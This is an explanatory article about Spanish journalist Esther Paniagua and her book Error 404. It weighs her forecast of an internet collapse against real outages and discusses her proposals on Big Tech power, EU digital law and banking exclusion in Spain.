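# Esther Paniagua on internet fragility, AI risks and digital rights in Spain

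## Who is Esther Paniagua, and how did she come to write Error 404?

Esther Paniagua is a Spanish freelance journalist who writes about science, technology and technology's effects on society. She was born in 1986, according to *Paniagua, Esther*, her record in the international library catalogue VIAF. Her best-known work is the 2021 essay *Error 404: ¿Preparados para un mundo sin internet?* ("Ready for a world without the internet?"), in which she argues that the internet could fail and that societies have not prepared for it. The book also covers disinformation, automated discrimination and Big Tech, the few very large companies that run the main search, social media, cloud and mobile services. In interviews since then, she has continued to discuss these subjects and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI).

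### Career

Paniagua called her route into science journalism "haphazard" in Falling Walls' *Esther Paniagua*, an interview that accompanied a 2017 press fellowship from Falling Walls, which organises a science conference in Berlin. As a journalism student she knew she would have to specialise, and she liked science and the environment. She received a fellowship from her university for a course in environmental journalism, then took a longer programme that also covered technology and health. The following summer she interned on the science section of a national newspaper. According to the dates in *Esther Paniagua*, her entry in a directory of professional women, she has worked freelance since July 2008, when she was about 22.

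By 2017 Paniagua was writing for the major Spanish dailies *El País* and *El Mundo*, their Sunday magazines, *National Geographic* and the popular science monthly *Muy Interesante*. In 2022 Barcelona Metròpolis, a magazine for which she has written about automation and access to digital banking, listed her outlets as *El País*, *Muy Interesante*, the technology site Xataka and the research pages of the online newspaper *El Español*. DES's *Esther Paniagua* (2022), a speaker biography from a technology fair, also lists her as a columnist for the magazine *TintaLibre*.

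It is unclear whether Paniagua was ever editor-in-chief of *MIT Technology Review*. iGuzzini's *Can we live without Internet?* (2023), an interview on the Italian lighting company's website, introduces her as a former holder of that post but doesn't name an edition. Neither of her own 2022 biographies mentions it. If she held the post, it was much more likely at the magazine's separate Spanish edition, since she works from Madrid and writes mainly in Spanish. The consultancy Opinno edits that edition as MIT's partner, according to its *The informative power of 'MIT Technology Review en español'* (2022). Another journalist, Marta del Amo, was editor-in-chief there at some point, according to her DES biography, *Marta del Amo*.

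Her prizes are better documented. By 2017 she had won the Vodafone Journalism Prize, reached the final of the European Science Writer of the Year award, and become a Global Shaper, a member of the World Economic Forum's network of young people. The Vodafone prize was for economic journalism, and she also has a Roche prize for journalism on personalised and precision medicine, according to Fundación Bankinter's *From digital users to responsible and aware citizens*. Both sponsors, a mobile operator and a drug company, belong to industries she covers. In 2019 she appeared on a list of Spain's hundred leading women, and *Forbes España* has put her among the hundred most creative Spaniards in business. According to the 2022 speaker biography, the Association of British Science Writers (ABSW) considers her one of Europe's best science writers. The association runs the European award, so the phrase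 most likely refers to her place among the 2017 finalists, a more modest honour.

Paniagua has also lectured in the executive master's program of a Spanish Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and on AI, cybersecurity and investigative journalism at the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid and elsewhere. She offers advice to think tanks, corporations and public institutions, according to her directory entry. She has written trend reports on AI, big data and disruptive business models for the innovation foundation of the Spanish bank Bankinter.

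Readers of her criticism of industry should know about this work. She names no clients in the directory entry, so it is unclear whether any company she writes about has paid for her advice. Her connection to Bankinter is public, and it matters most for judging praise of her. The foundation's staff called *Error 404* "enlightening, courageous, and motivating", and on the same page they said she had written reports for them. Because they had hired her, their praise carries little weight as a review.

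### Her way of working

When Falling Walls asked Paniagua in 2017 for a book, film or song that had changed her outlook, she chose *What the Bleep Do We Know!?*, a film that mixes quantum physics with spirituality to support a metaphysical message. Its success, and the number of people around her who believed it, left her with "a strong need to fight against misinformation, charlatanism and pseudoscience".

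In the same interview, she criticised her own profession. She cited that year's national survey, in which about 40 per cent of Spaniards said they were very interested in science, yet almost half thought their own scientific education was poor. Television was the public's main source of science news but gave science the least coverage, while digital outlets preferred curiosities to real research. Spanish scientists were emigrating and research budgets kept shrinking, but the public had not joined researchers in pressing the government, and she said, "I think we may be doing something wrong."

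She was hopeful about AI. Asked which discoveries would change the world, she listed immunology, genetics, AI, graphene and renewable energy. She said AI would speed up the use of knowledge, make knowledge easier to get, make all sorts of processes more efficient and "expand our human capacity". She mentioned no risks, but the question invited good news, so her answer is weak evidence of what she thought about dangers at the time. She wrote with similar optimism elsewhere. The World Economic Forum's *Esther Paniagua*, an undated author page, includes an article in which she presents the MIT Media Lab, an American university laboratory, as the world's window onto a better future. Her tone on AI is far darker in later interviews.

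Paniagua (2022) describes the change in *Siamo ancora in tempo* ("We are still in time"), the introduction to the Italian edition of *Error 404*, but does not date it or tie it to any event. She recalls that she chose science and technology because research was always a source of good news, such as discoveries that improve health and machines that go where people cannot. She later became disenchanted because some inventions had done social harm through illegal, dishonest or morally objectionable use, and technical progress did not always turn into human progress. She decided to focus on what she calls the B-side.

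In the introduction to *Error 404*, Paniagua also explains her view of journalism. She has always defended investigative reporting as a way to bring about change, and she thinks the media should offer the public possible answers as well as check power and expose corruption. She calls this constructive journalism and describes her own outlook as realist optimism. She tells readers that she wants to teach, raise the alarm and propose remedies. The book is closer to advocacy built on reporting than to a neutral survey of risks, and its forecasts need checking with that in mind.

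### Where the idea came from

The book started with a remark by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher at Tufts University known for his work on consciousness and evolution. In March 2014, Dennett told a TED audience that the internet would fall and that waves of panic would follow around the world. García (2014) reported the speech in *El País* and interviewed Dennett about it. Dennett said people's only chance was to get through the first 48 hours, and that they needed a lifeboat to do it.

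He used "lifeboat" to mean a circle of people to rely on. Clubs, congregations and churches had once given everyone such a circle, but he thought the internet had nearly wiped them out. He asked García to picture an American morning with no television or phone signal, when nobody dares to drive because the petrol in the tank may be the last. Only people who build bunkers and store weapons would be ready, and he did not want them to be the last hope. He denied that any of this was apocalyptic. He said that any expert would agree a collapse was a matter of time, and that he trusted people to prepare. He put the chance that he was wrong at 20 per cent.

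The reporter was Toni García, a friend of Paniagua's who writes books about food and film and has no great enthusiasm for technology. He thought the remark could be the basis for a book but never wrote it. Paniagua had spent her career on technology and had no plans for a book either, until García told her about the conversation and his idea. After that, she writes, she could think of nothing else. She began to research the hypothesis, decided it was sound, and felt more urgency the more she read. Then the Covid-19 pandemic pushed even more of daily life online, and while she was writing, there was a series of large outages, which she saw as small-scale trials of the real thing.

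As Paniagua worked, the book grew from an account of an internet collapse into a broad criticism of how the internet works now. By the time she wrote the introduction, the collapse still mattered to her, but she cared most about the causes and consequences of dependence on the network, including phone addiction, online hatred, precarious work on digital platforms, censorship and the environmental impact of computing.

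By this account, Paniagua reached her conclusion before she did the research. She is candid about this, and adds that everything happening around her took on meaning in light of the book. A writer in that state finds confirmation easily, so the quality of the original prediction matters more, and Dennett had been much less sure of himself a year before he spoke at TED.

In 2013 the website Edge asked a group of thinkers what we should be worried about. In *Living Without The Internet For A Couple Of Weeks*, Dennett (2013) recalled fearing in the early 1980s that computers would divide the world into a rich, technically skilled class and everyone else. Instead, the internet and cheap phones spread the technology to billions. He now worried about the dependence this had created. Teenagers with laptops could probe the world's electronic weak spots for hours a day at almost no cost, and one of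 them might eventually find a way to bring the network down. Yet he also described the internet as so decentralised and redundant that it was "almost invulnerable". He proposed nationwide drills for a long blackout, like the lifeboat drill on a cruise ship. He admitted that he had "scant confidence" in his own hunches about what would go wrong, and ended by asking, "Are there any experts on this topic?"

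In 2013 Dennett treated a long blackout as a possibility worth rehearsing and did not know whether anyone had studied it. In 2014 he told García that any expert would confirm it was coming. García's report contains no named expert, no technical explanation of how the network would fail, and no date by which the forecast could be proved wrong. Dennett's remark is a reasonable warning about dependence on the internet, but as evidence that the internet will collapse, it is the opinion of a distinguished philosopher speaking outside his field. Paniagua's case therefore has to rest on what she found afterwards.

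Paniagua later spoke with Dennett himself about a possible collapse. The Spanish magazine *Ethic* published the conversation after his death and lists it under *Esther Paniagua*, its page of her articles. Retellings have attributed his sentence to her. *Vamos todos ficar sem internet afirma jornalista espanhola*, Menos Fios' second-hand account of an interview she gave to the BBC, reports that she predicted "waves of worldwide panic", nearly the words Dennett used at TED. In her introduction, she credits the line to him but also makes the forecast herself, writing that the question is when the blackout will happen, not whether it will.

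### Editions and translations

Debate, an imprint of Penguin Random House in Spain, published *Error 404* on 14 October 2021, according to the bookseller momox books. Einaudi published the Italian edition, translated by Marta Zucchelli, in 2022. The German edition is subtitled *Der Ausfall des Internets und seine Folgen für die Welt* ("The failure of the internet and its consequences for the world"), which is closer to a statement of fact than the Spanish subtitle, a question. According to Paniagua's directory entry, the book has been translated into six languages, but the entry does not name them, and only the German and Italian editions are known.

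García moderated a presentation of the book, announced in CASA SEAT's *Ready for a world without the Internet?*. He also called the book a terrifying and well-documented account of the end of the world, in a line quoted in Bookshare's library listing, *Error 404* (2021). His praise is not independent, since he gave Paniagua the idea for the book. Miguel Aguilar, who runs the Debate imprint, interviewed her at the Hay Festival, a literary festival, according to its event page, *Esther Paniagua in conversation with Miguel Aguilar*. The organisers tied that talk to Spain's turn as guest country at the 2022 Frankfurt book fair. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle had already made a video about the book in May 2022, and in 2023 Paniagua presented it at the festival's Colombian edition in Cartagena.

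### The title, the internet and the web

Paniagua uses "Error 404", which most people know as the message for a dead link, as a symbol for the loss of the whole network. Taken literally, the message means nearly the opposite, because it reports a missing web page over an internet connection that still works. The internet is the network itself, made up of cables, radio links and routing equipment, together with the shared rules computers use to pass data across them. The web is one use of that network, consisting of the linked pages and applications that people open in a browser. Email, internet telephony and many payment systems also run over the internet and can work without any web page.

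To open a web page, a browser first looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a distributed directory that turns names into the numerical addresses computers need. It then connects across the internet to the computer at that address, the server, and requests a particular page. The server replies with a three-digit code, usually followed by some content. Code 200 means the request succeeded, while 404 means the server received the request but found nothing at that location, perhaps because somebody deleted the page or mistyped the link.

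A person who sees a 404 has therefore used a working internet connection, because the request reached a server and the server replied. If the network had failed, no reply would arrive, and the browser would show its own message, for instance that it could not find the server.

Journalists writing about the book have often blurred the distinction between the web and the internet. The iGuzzini interviewer took the title as a hint at the collapse of the web, and the Menos Fios report describes panic after the end of the "www". A failure of the internet would be much larger than a failure of the web. On 8 June 2021, in one of the outages Paniagua recounts in her introduction, a software error at the cloud company Fastly took thousands of sites offline for about an hour, among them Amazon, Spotify and *The New York Times*, but the internet continued to carry other traffic. If the internet itself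 failed, the web would go down with it, along with every other service that depends on the network.

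## Why does she think the internet could fail, and is she right?

Paniagua argues that the internet has weak points that an accident or an attack could break. She says few of the hospitals, banks, shops and public offices that depend on it could work for long without it, so a long outage would bring shortages, panic and eventually disorder. She opens her introduction with E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, whose characters live in underground cells and rely on one machine for everything. She sees the internet, together with big data and AI, as the modern version of that machine, and thinks it could also stop.

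Paniagua argues in her book that the internet could fail because of faults in the DNS, attacks on the few companies that host most popular sites, damage to undersea cables, solar storms, hostile foreign powers or avoidable human error. Patricia Vargas Portillo, who teaches at the Spanish business school ESIC, lists these causes in her review of the book for a Universidad de Jaén journal.

Whether Paniagua is right depends on whether "fail" means that a large online service stops working, a country loses its connection, or the whole network collapses. Most of her examples are of services stopping, but her forecast is about the whole network.

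### How computers find a site

The Internet Society (2026), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, explains that a browser's DNS lookup goes first to a resolver, a computer usually run by the user's internet provider. If the resolver has no recent copy of the answer, it works down a hierarchy of servers. For a site ending in .es, it contacts a root server at the top of the DNS, which directs it to the servers for .es. Those direct it to the site's own name servers, which supply the address. The resolver then stores the answer for a period set by the site's owner.

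The damage from a DNS fault depends on where in the hierarchy it occurs. Vargas Portillo repeats two of the book's examples, a failure of .es names and a full day when Sweden was inaccessible. The Swedish example is almost certainly the October 2009 failure, when a missing full stop in a file broke every name ending in .se. Technicians corrected the file in about an hour, but some resolvers kept the bad answers for up to a day. "Inaccessible" overstates what happened, because Swedes could still open sites with other endings.

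Data needs a route to reach an address. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, run by telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and others. These networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach through it, and the neighbours pass the announcement on, adding themselves to the path. When a cable breaks, the networks at either end withdraw the routes that used it, and traffic moves to another path if there is one.

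The designers of BGP assumed that network operators would be honest. In 2008 Pakistan's state telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing a false route to it. The announcement leaked abroad, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and never reached YouTube. Many networks now check digitally signed records of who may announce which addresses, though these checks don't stop every kind of false route.

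Paniagua appears to have been describing BGP in her BBC interview. In a second-hand account by Menos Fios, an Angolan technology site, she recalls hackers who showed the US Senate in 1998 that they could bring down the whole network in 30 minutes, using a flaw in a basic protocol that helps information flow efficiently. But the hackers, a group called L0pht, only told the senators they could do it, without demonstrating it, and nobody has done it in the 28 years since.

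### The fourteen keyholders

The publicity for the book emphasized the people who hold "the keys to the Internet", a phrase from CASA SEAT's announcement. Vargas Portillo describes them as fourteen guardians of the master keys that allow control of the network. According to Menos Fios, the DNS is "in the hands" of these fourteen people, who meet twice a year.

The people exist, but they have much less power than this. The DNS originally had no way to prove that an answer was genuine, so an attacker could send users to a false address. Engineers added DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures, to prevent this. The Spanish security company jtsec says it depends on seven physical keys held by fourteen people. More exactly, two guarded sites in the United States have seven keyholders each. Their keys open deposit boxes containing smart cards, and at least three of the cards are needed to switch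 on the device that stores the master signing key for the top of the DNS. At each ceremony, staff use that device to prepare about three months of signatures.

The danger is that if the key ceremonies stopped for months, the signatures would expire and resolvers that check them would reject the answers they received. Operators could respond by turning the checks off, which would make the DNS less secure but keep it working. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed a ceremony by several days, and users noticed nothing. That April, during the pandemic, staff produced nine months' worth of signatures in one session because keyholders could not travel. A keyholder can't switch off a website, read anyone's traffic or change a route.

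### The Facebook outage

On 4 October 2021, ten days before *Error 404* came out, Facebook and its services WhatsApp and Instagram went offline for about six hours. The company then had about 3.5 billion monthly users.

According to Facebook, the outage began during routine maintenance. An engineer issued a command to check the capacity of the company's backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone, and a program that should have blocked it failed because of a bug.

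Facebook kept its name servers at smaller sites around the world. Engineers had set them to withdraw their BGP routes whenever they lost contact with the data centres, since that normally meant a fault at one site and users could go to another. This time every site lost contact at once, so they all withdrew their routes. The name servers were still running, but other networks no longer had a path to them. Resolvers could not find an address for facebook.com, and apps flooded them with repeated requests.

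Many of the internal tools Facebook's staff used to diagnose faults depended on the same systems and had stopped too, so the company had to send engineers to the data centres. Security measures there slowed them down. After restoring the backbone, they brought services back gradually, because a sudden surge in traffic could have overloaded the equipment and the power supply.

This outage is good evidence for part of Paniagua's case. One mistake cut off the main means of communication for people in many countries, and the repair took longer because the repair tools depended on the broken network. But other networks kept exchanging traffic, and millions of people moved to rival messaging apps the same day. Menos Fios wrongly connects the outage to more sophisticated hacking methods, since Facebook found no attack. It is unclear whether that connection came from Paniagua or the site.

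### Large services do fail

In her introduction, Paniagua describes a 45-minute Google outage in December 2020. The company's login system ran short of storage space, and every service except search became inaccessible. Thermostats, lights and smoke detectors stopped responding too. A few weeks earlier, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, had disabled vacuum cleaners and door entry systems. She concludes that it's easy to black out much of the internet, even by accident, because so few companies run its services.

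Later events support her on this. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to *Resiliencia digital y vulnerabilidad tecnológica* (2024), a note from Funcas, a Spanish savings banks' foundation. CrowdStrike (2024) says it released the update at 04:09 UTC to gather data on new attack techniques. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost the use of computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The internet was working normally, which let the update reach so many machines so fast.

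Paniagua commented on the failure on X, but the only available record of her post is an anonymous note from the next day in Birdwatch Archive (2024), a collection of users' corrections to posts. Its writer says she was wrong because the fault lay in CrowdStrike's product, not in Windows or Microsoft's own antivirus program. The archive doesn't reproduce her post, so the note is weak evidence that she made a mistake.

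The cloud outages of late 2025 came closer to what she describes. On 20 October, two automated processes at AWS interfered with each other and left the DNS entry for an important database service empty. The problems spread to other AWS services and lasted about 15 hours, affecting banks, games and messaging apps in many countries. A faulty configuration change in Microsoft's cloud caused another long outage on 29 October. On 18 November, an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects about a fifth of all websites, and made X and ChatGPT inaccessible for hours.

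In November 2026, several large systems failed within a week. Microsoft's Outlook and Teams went down in more than 70 countries for almost 24 hours, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) in *Fortune*. US aviation authorities then grounded every flight in the country for about four hours, after a contractor had been installing a new router. A software bug at JPMorgan Chase caused "ripple effects throughout the financial system", according to an Associated Press report quoted in *Apple and Other Outages* (Tsai, 2026). Apple also had an outage, which it blamed on a faulty internal update.

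Nield (2026), in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'*, called it the worst week for major outages in 13 years. It was less unusual by the count of Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints. The site recorded four large outages that week, each with more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day, and it recorded more in two other weeks of the previous year. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, told Gioino that large outages had become rarer since about 2022, and that most were "fairly self-contained and remedied quite quickly".

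Paniagua's forecast is therefore correct for large services, but it predicts little, because Downdetector records a large outage slightly more than once a week. Her argument depends more on whether the failures are linked. Giles saw nothing connecting those of November 2026. The US senator Mark Warner suspected a common cause, according to *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026), a *Washington Post* report carried by Newsday. AI tools were finding software flaws so quickly that companies had to rush out repairs, and he thought this was straining systems built for a slower pace. If he is right, many companies could break their own systems in the same period without any attack, which would be more dangerous than a run of coincidences.

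### Countries can go offline

Whole countries have lost most or all of their connection several times. Menos Fios reports that Paniagua pointed to Yemen, where cable damage cut access in 2020, and to Tonga, where a volcanic eruption broke the only international cable in January 2022. Repairs in Tonga took about five weeks. Governments also cut connections deliberately. Vargas Portillo cites the book's example of Kashmir, which India disconnected for about seven months from 2019.

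A power cut across mainland Spain and Portugal took most of Spain offline on 28 April 2025. At 12:33 the Iberian grid lost 15,000 megawatts, about 60 per cent of Spain's demand at the time, according to grid operator figures published in Revista Poble, a local magazine. Investigators later traced the collapse to excess voltage spreading through the grid and found no cyberattack.

Telephone and internet services then failed too because every part of a signal's path needs power, as the engineer Héctor Esteban González explained in Science Media Centre Spain's *Why telecommunications were so vulnerable during the blackout* (2025). Home routers stopped at once, and mobile masts stopped when their batteries ran out. Data centres with generators kept working, but most people could not connect to them. Mitchell (2025) called electricity "the ultimate limiting factor" in *Spain Power Outage Uncovers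 Limitations of Region’s Internet Resilience*, written for the Internet Society.

The blackout confirms that a modern European country can lose nearly all its internet access within hours. According to Vargas Portillo, the book claims that losing the internet would end in something like a complete power cut, but in Iberia the power failed first. Trains, lifts and card terminals stopped mainly for lack of electricity, so the blackout is weak evidence of what an internet failure would do if the power stayed on. It is unclear what Paniagua thought of the blackout or of later outages.

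### A total collapse is much less likely

No recorded outage has come close to a collapse of the whole internet, and engineers have good reasons to think one unlikely. No central machine carries the traffic or chooses the routes. The networks belong to different owners, use equipment from several makers and connect at many places. The root of the DNS runs on well over a thousand machines around the world, and resolvers store its answers, so few users would notice a short failure there. The Internet Society's *Apagones de Internet* (2025), a brief on shutdowns, recommends building many separate exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, because they avoid a single "kill switch" and limit the size of an outage.

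Paniagua thinks the internet could fail because its ownership has become concentrated, even though the network was designed to be spread out. According to Vargas Portillo, her book claims that almost all websites are on the servers of four corporations and warns of a coordinated attack on them. "Almost all" is too strong, since Cloudflare, the largest such company, handles about a fifth of websites. Still, losing four such companies at once would be a catastrophe for the web, and many people would feel they had lost the internet. Email on independent servers, private company links and many smaller sites would survive, and engineers could use the parts of the network that still worked to repair the rest.

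A fault would have to strike many independent operators at once and outlast their attempts to isolate it to bring down the network itself. A flaw in widely used routing equipment could affect that many operators. In August 2010 researchers sent an unusual but valid BGP message, and some Cisco routers corrupted it as they passed it on, which caused neighbouring routers to drop their connections. The fault disturbed about 1 per cent of the internet, and the researchers stopped the experiment within half an hour. A deliberate attack could be larger and harder to stop, but the attacker would need to keep it going while thousands of operators disconnected the source.

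A severe solar storm is the most serious natural threat to the internet. Vargas Portillo cites the book's figures from the US National Research Council, which estimate up to two trillion dollars in damage and up to ten years for recovery. Those estimates mainly concern power grids. Some researchers feared that a storm would also burn out the devices that boost signals in long undersea cables, because the cables carry electric current to power them. Engineers at Google later measured voltage changes in four ocean cables during solar storms and calculated that even a repeat of the 1859 storm would not damage such cables. The power grid is more vulnerable, as it was in the Iberian blackout.

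Paniagua has not shown that a blackout of the whole internet is only a matter of time. She gives no date, so no number of years without a blackout could prove her wrong, and all her examples are faults that stayed within one company, one set of domain names or one region.

### Would disorder follow after 48 hours?

The last step in Paniagua's argument is the least well supported. Vargas Portillo repeats the book's claim that anarchy would come after 48 hours without the internet, along with shortages and trouble for hospitals, pharmacies and anyone who pays by card. In the Menos Fios account, Paniagua attributes the figure to unnamed intelligence specialists, who say that panic would begin by then and people would fear for their survival. Dennett used the same number in 2014 without explaining it.

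Her own example of Kashmir counts against the 48-hour figure. Vargas Portillo notes that the consequences there did not seem so extreme, although people could not communicate or pay some bills, and businesses lost a lot of money. Tonga also got through five weeks with very limited satellite links. Neither case is conclusive, because Indian troops filled Kashmir's streets, Tonga received help from abroad, and both were less dependent on digital payment than Spain is. A worldwide failure would leave no unaffected country to send help. The Iberian blackout caused no general disorder, but it ended within a day for most people, well short of 48 hours.

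The outages of November 2026 caused more fear than disorder. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 US flights over three days after a ground stop of about four hours, and some passengers slept in airports. This supports her view that a short fault can have long-lasting effects when an essential service has no adequate fallback. Milmo, Gupta and Down (2026) reported in *Ciberataques, el boom de la IA y teorías de la conspiración* that many people also came to believe the world's communication systems were under attack. US officials said they had no evidence of an attack, but in a real internet collapse they would have few ways to correct such a rumour.

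Some preparation is worthwhile even if the collapse never comes. Five days after the Facebook outage, David Arroyo, a cybersecurity researcher at Spain's national research council, suggested in *El Periódico* that people learn to find information without Google, keep important files outside the cloud, and store contacts on paper. His institute, ITEFI, reproduced the remarks. All of these steps would help in an ordinary outage.

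### How reviewers and interviewers received the argument

The book came out at a receptive moment. According to Telos, the magazine of the phone company Telefónica's foundation, rumours were circulating in Spain in the autumn of 2021 that a cyberattack, a solar storm or a chain of failures would cause a great blackout, and some people thought it wise to stock up.

Vargas Portillo recommends the book to anyone who wants to understand the internet's dangers. She thinks a collapse is fairly likely at some point, and denies that the scenario is apocalyptic. But she repeats the claims about the 48 hours, the fourteen guardians and the Swedish outage without checking them, so her agreement adds little to the evidence. She notes that Paniagua worries as much about the internet decaying from within as about sabotage from outside.

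The broadcasters focused on the collapse. DW's *Internet blackout* (2022), a video of under five minutes, was subtitled "The looming threat of collapse". The BBC interview spread further through retellings, including one by Menos Fios that attributes Dennett's line about waves of panic to Paniagua. Hay Festival advertised *Esther Paniagua in conversation with Diego Agudelo* (2023), held in Medellín, as a discussion of how a worldwide collapse could happen and what would follow. The organisers wrote of "the day when the Internet collapses worldwide" as if it were certain, and also promised a discussion of how to reverse the internet's "self-destruction".

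## What does she want changed in Big Tech's power and in digital rights?

In *Error 404*, Paniagua considers an outcome worse than a worldwide blackout. According to Vargas Portillo, she describes a society without democratic values, in which people live under extreme surveillance and do not own the data they generate. Paniagua blames a few companies that took over the internet while nobody was supervising it. She wants governments to limit those companies' power, and she wants the public to learn more about digital risks and pay for more of what it uses online.

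### The "original sin"

Paniagua told an interviewer for iGuzzini that the internet's original sin was a lack of supervision, rather than its free and open beginnings, as the interviewer had suggested. She said commercial use is not bad in itself, but no one foresaw it, so nobody set up rules or provided resources to oversee it. In her view, people in a capitalist world will exploit every opportunity to make money, and the lack of rules let a few "parasitic" giants exploit the whole network.

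Ethan Zuckerman, an American media scholar who wrote the code for one of the first pop-up adverts, had used the same phrase in 2014 to refer to advertising. If he is right, online services need another way to earn money, whereas Paniagua's view would let them keep their adverts as long as someone sets limits and enforces them.

Her history is only partly right, because governments did foresee commercial use. The US National Science Foundation, which funded the internet's main backbone, barred most commercial traffic from it until the early 1990s. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a plan for online trade that let private companies lead, so light regulation was a deliberate choice. Europe had data protection rules from 1995 and could already block mergers. US and European regulators still let Google buy the advertising company DoubleClick and Facebook buy WhatsApp, so weak enforcement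 probably explains Big Tech's power as much as missing rules do.

The writer Cory Doctorow, a critic of technology monopolies, told Buxton and Matsheza (2023), in *Aprovechar los medios informáticos*, that the internet has turned into five giant websites full of screenshots, a line he credits to a New Zealand programmer. He sees the same concentration as Paniagua, but in his books he traces it to decades of lax competition policy and to laws that stop rivals from connecting their products to those of the giants. Economists also attribute it to the way social networks grow. A network becomes more useful as more people join, and each extra user costs it almost nothing, so the largest tends to keep growing. Some concentration would therefore have been likely even with good supervision.

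### Free services, advertising and the press

"If everything is free, then we ourselves become the product," Paniagua told iGuzzini. A company that charges its users nothing usually earns money by selling advertisers access to them. It can charge more for an advert if it knows what each person reads, buys and visits, so it collects that data. It also earns more the longer people stay, so it has a reason to design services that are hard to stop using. In her introduction, Paniagua also lists manipulation and disinformation among the harms.

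She adds that Google and social networks take much of the advertising money that used to go to the press, and that this harms the quality of journalism. Publishers have struggled to make up the loss with subscriptions because readers expect news to be free.

The link between data collection and the press has the best support. In November 2025 a Madrid court ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to pay 479 million euros to Spanish publishers and news agencies. It found that Meta had broken data protection law for five years to target its adverts, and had gained an unfair advantage over newspapers competing for the same advertisers. Meta said it would appeal. Two months earlier the European Commission had fined Google 2.95 billion euros for favouring its own services in online advertising.

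But Big Tech did not cause all of the decline. Newspapers also lost their small ads for jobs, flats and cars to specialist websites, which had little to do with social media. Spain's attempt to make Google pay for news went badly. After a 2014 law imposed a compulsory fee for showing extracts, Google closed its Spanish news service for more than seven years, and small publications lost more of their readers than large ones.

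Evidence for manipulation is weaker. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one. Over three months, these users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. In an earlier experiment, researchers paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. The participants became slightly happier and less polarised, but knew less about the news. Feed design clearly affects how long people stay, which supports Paniagua, but its effect on their opinions over a few months looks small. Neither experiment could measure the effect of many years of use, or of everyone leaving at once.

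The line about people becoming the product is also too simple. Wikipedia and the messaging app Signal are free and do not sell their users' attention, while many televisions and cars collect data from people who have paid for them. In 2023 Meta began offering Europeans a choice between paying a monthly fee and being tracked. The European Commission fined it 200 million euros in 2025 for not offering a free version that used less of their data. Paying protects privacy only if the company agrees to stop collecting data or the law requires it to. Paniagua's case for rules is therefore stronger than her case for paying, although she is right that journalists and programmers need a wage.

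### Her proposals

Fundación Bankinter sorts the book's proposals into individual, collective, government and business measures. They all reflect Paniagua's view that social values should guide how people govern technology and that citizens have to take some of the responsibility.

She proposes teaching people critical thinking from childhood, along with basic cybersecurity and how to recognise manipulation. She warns that growing up with digital devices does not make people aware of their dangers. Schools can teach these skills at modest cost, and doing so should help against fraud. Teaching can do much less about market power, since even a careful user cannot see what a company does with data or refuse a service that an employer requires.

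Her collective measures are civil society projects to rebuild the internet as a free, open and supportive space, including sharing schemes and "collaborative cities" that involve public authorities. Barcelona, for example, developed Decidim, free software that lets residents propose and debate policies, and other cities have adopted it. But alternatives to the big platforms are much smaller. Mastodon, a social network that volunteers and small organisations run on their own servers, has around a million active users a month, while Meta has billions. People stay where their friends are, so alternatives need help from the law. The EU now requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival apps that request it, but has no such rule for social networks.

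Paniagua asks governments for common rules to stop harmful conduct by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft, without regulating everything. The EU has adopted much of what she asks for. Fundación Carolina, a Spanish foundation that works with Latin America, lists the main laws as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act of 2022. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to use personal data. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms may not target adverts at children by profiling them, and the largest must offer a feed that does not depend on profiling. The Digital Markets Act stops the most powerful companies from ranking their own products above rivals' products and from combining data across their services without consent. Paniagua was supporting a change already under way, since the Commission had proposed both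 2022 laws ten months before *Error 404* came out.

She also wants international principles and a digital trade zone whose members would have to follow enforceable rules on privacy, discrimination and human rights. The closest thing in EU law is the system for sending personal data abroad. Data can move freely to a country if the Commission decides that the country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. The EU's highest court struck down such arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020 because of American surveillance. Both times the two sides negotiated a replacement because so much trade depended on the data transfers. A wider zone would face the same conflict between enforcement and trade whenever a large member broke the rules.

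American politics makes a worldwide agreement even harder. Muñoz Larroa (2026), in *Big Tech, competencia económica y captura del Estado*, examines the failure of a US bill that would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products, and links it to the companies' hold over the state. A Senate committee approved the bill in 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. US court rulings have been mixed. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search but later declined to make it sell its browser, and in 2025 another judge rejected the government's monopoly case against Meta.

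The business proposals are the least convincing. Paniagua favours stakeholder capitalism, in which companies consider workers, customers, society and the planet as well as shareholders. As evidence of demand, the foundation cites a figure that 71 per cent of consumers would lose trust in a brand that put profit before people. Survey answers are a poor guide to whether people will leave a service that all their friends use. The heads of Apple and Amazon signed a public commitment to stakeholders in 2019, and regulators have since pursued both companies for abusing their market power. Voluntary promises seem to need the government measures to back them up.

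### Access to banking in Spain

Paniagua's most detailed writing on a Spanish digital right is *The FinTech gap is not a “senior citizen” issue* (2022), an article for Barcelona City Council's magazine. It appeared a few months after Carlos San Juan, a 78-year-old pensioner, started a petition called "I'm old, not an idiot" against banks that pushed customers towards apps and cash machines they could not use.

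She agrees that older people suffer most from digital exclusion. Nearly 77 per cent of them did not bank online, according to a 2019 report for a pensioners' union. Between 2008 and the end of 2020, Spain lost 51 per cent of its bank branches and Catalonia lost 64 per cent. But more than 40 per cent of the whole population lacked basic digital skills, and poverty, disability, little schooling and rural life all made exclusion more likely. Her extreme example is an older woman with no job, a low income and limited education who lives in the countryside.

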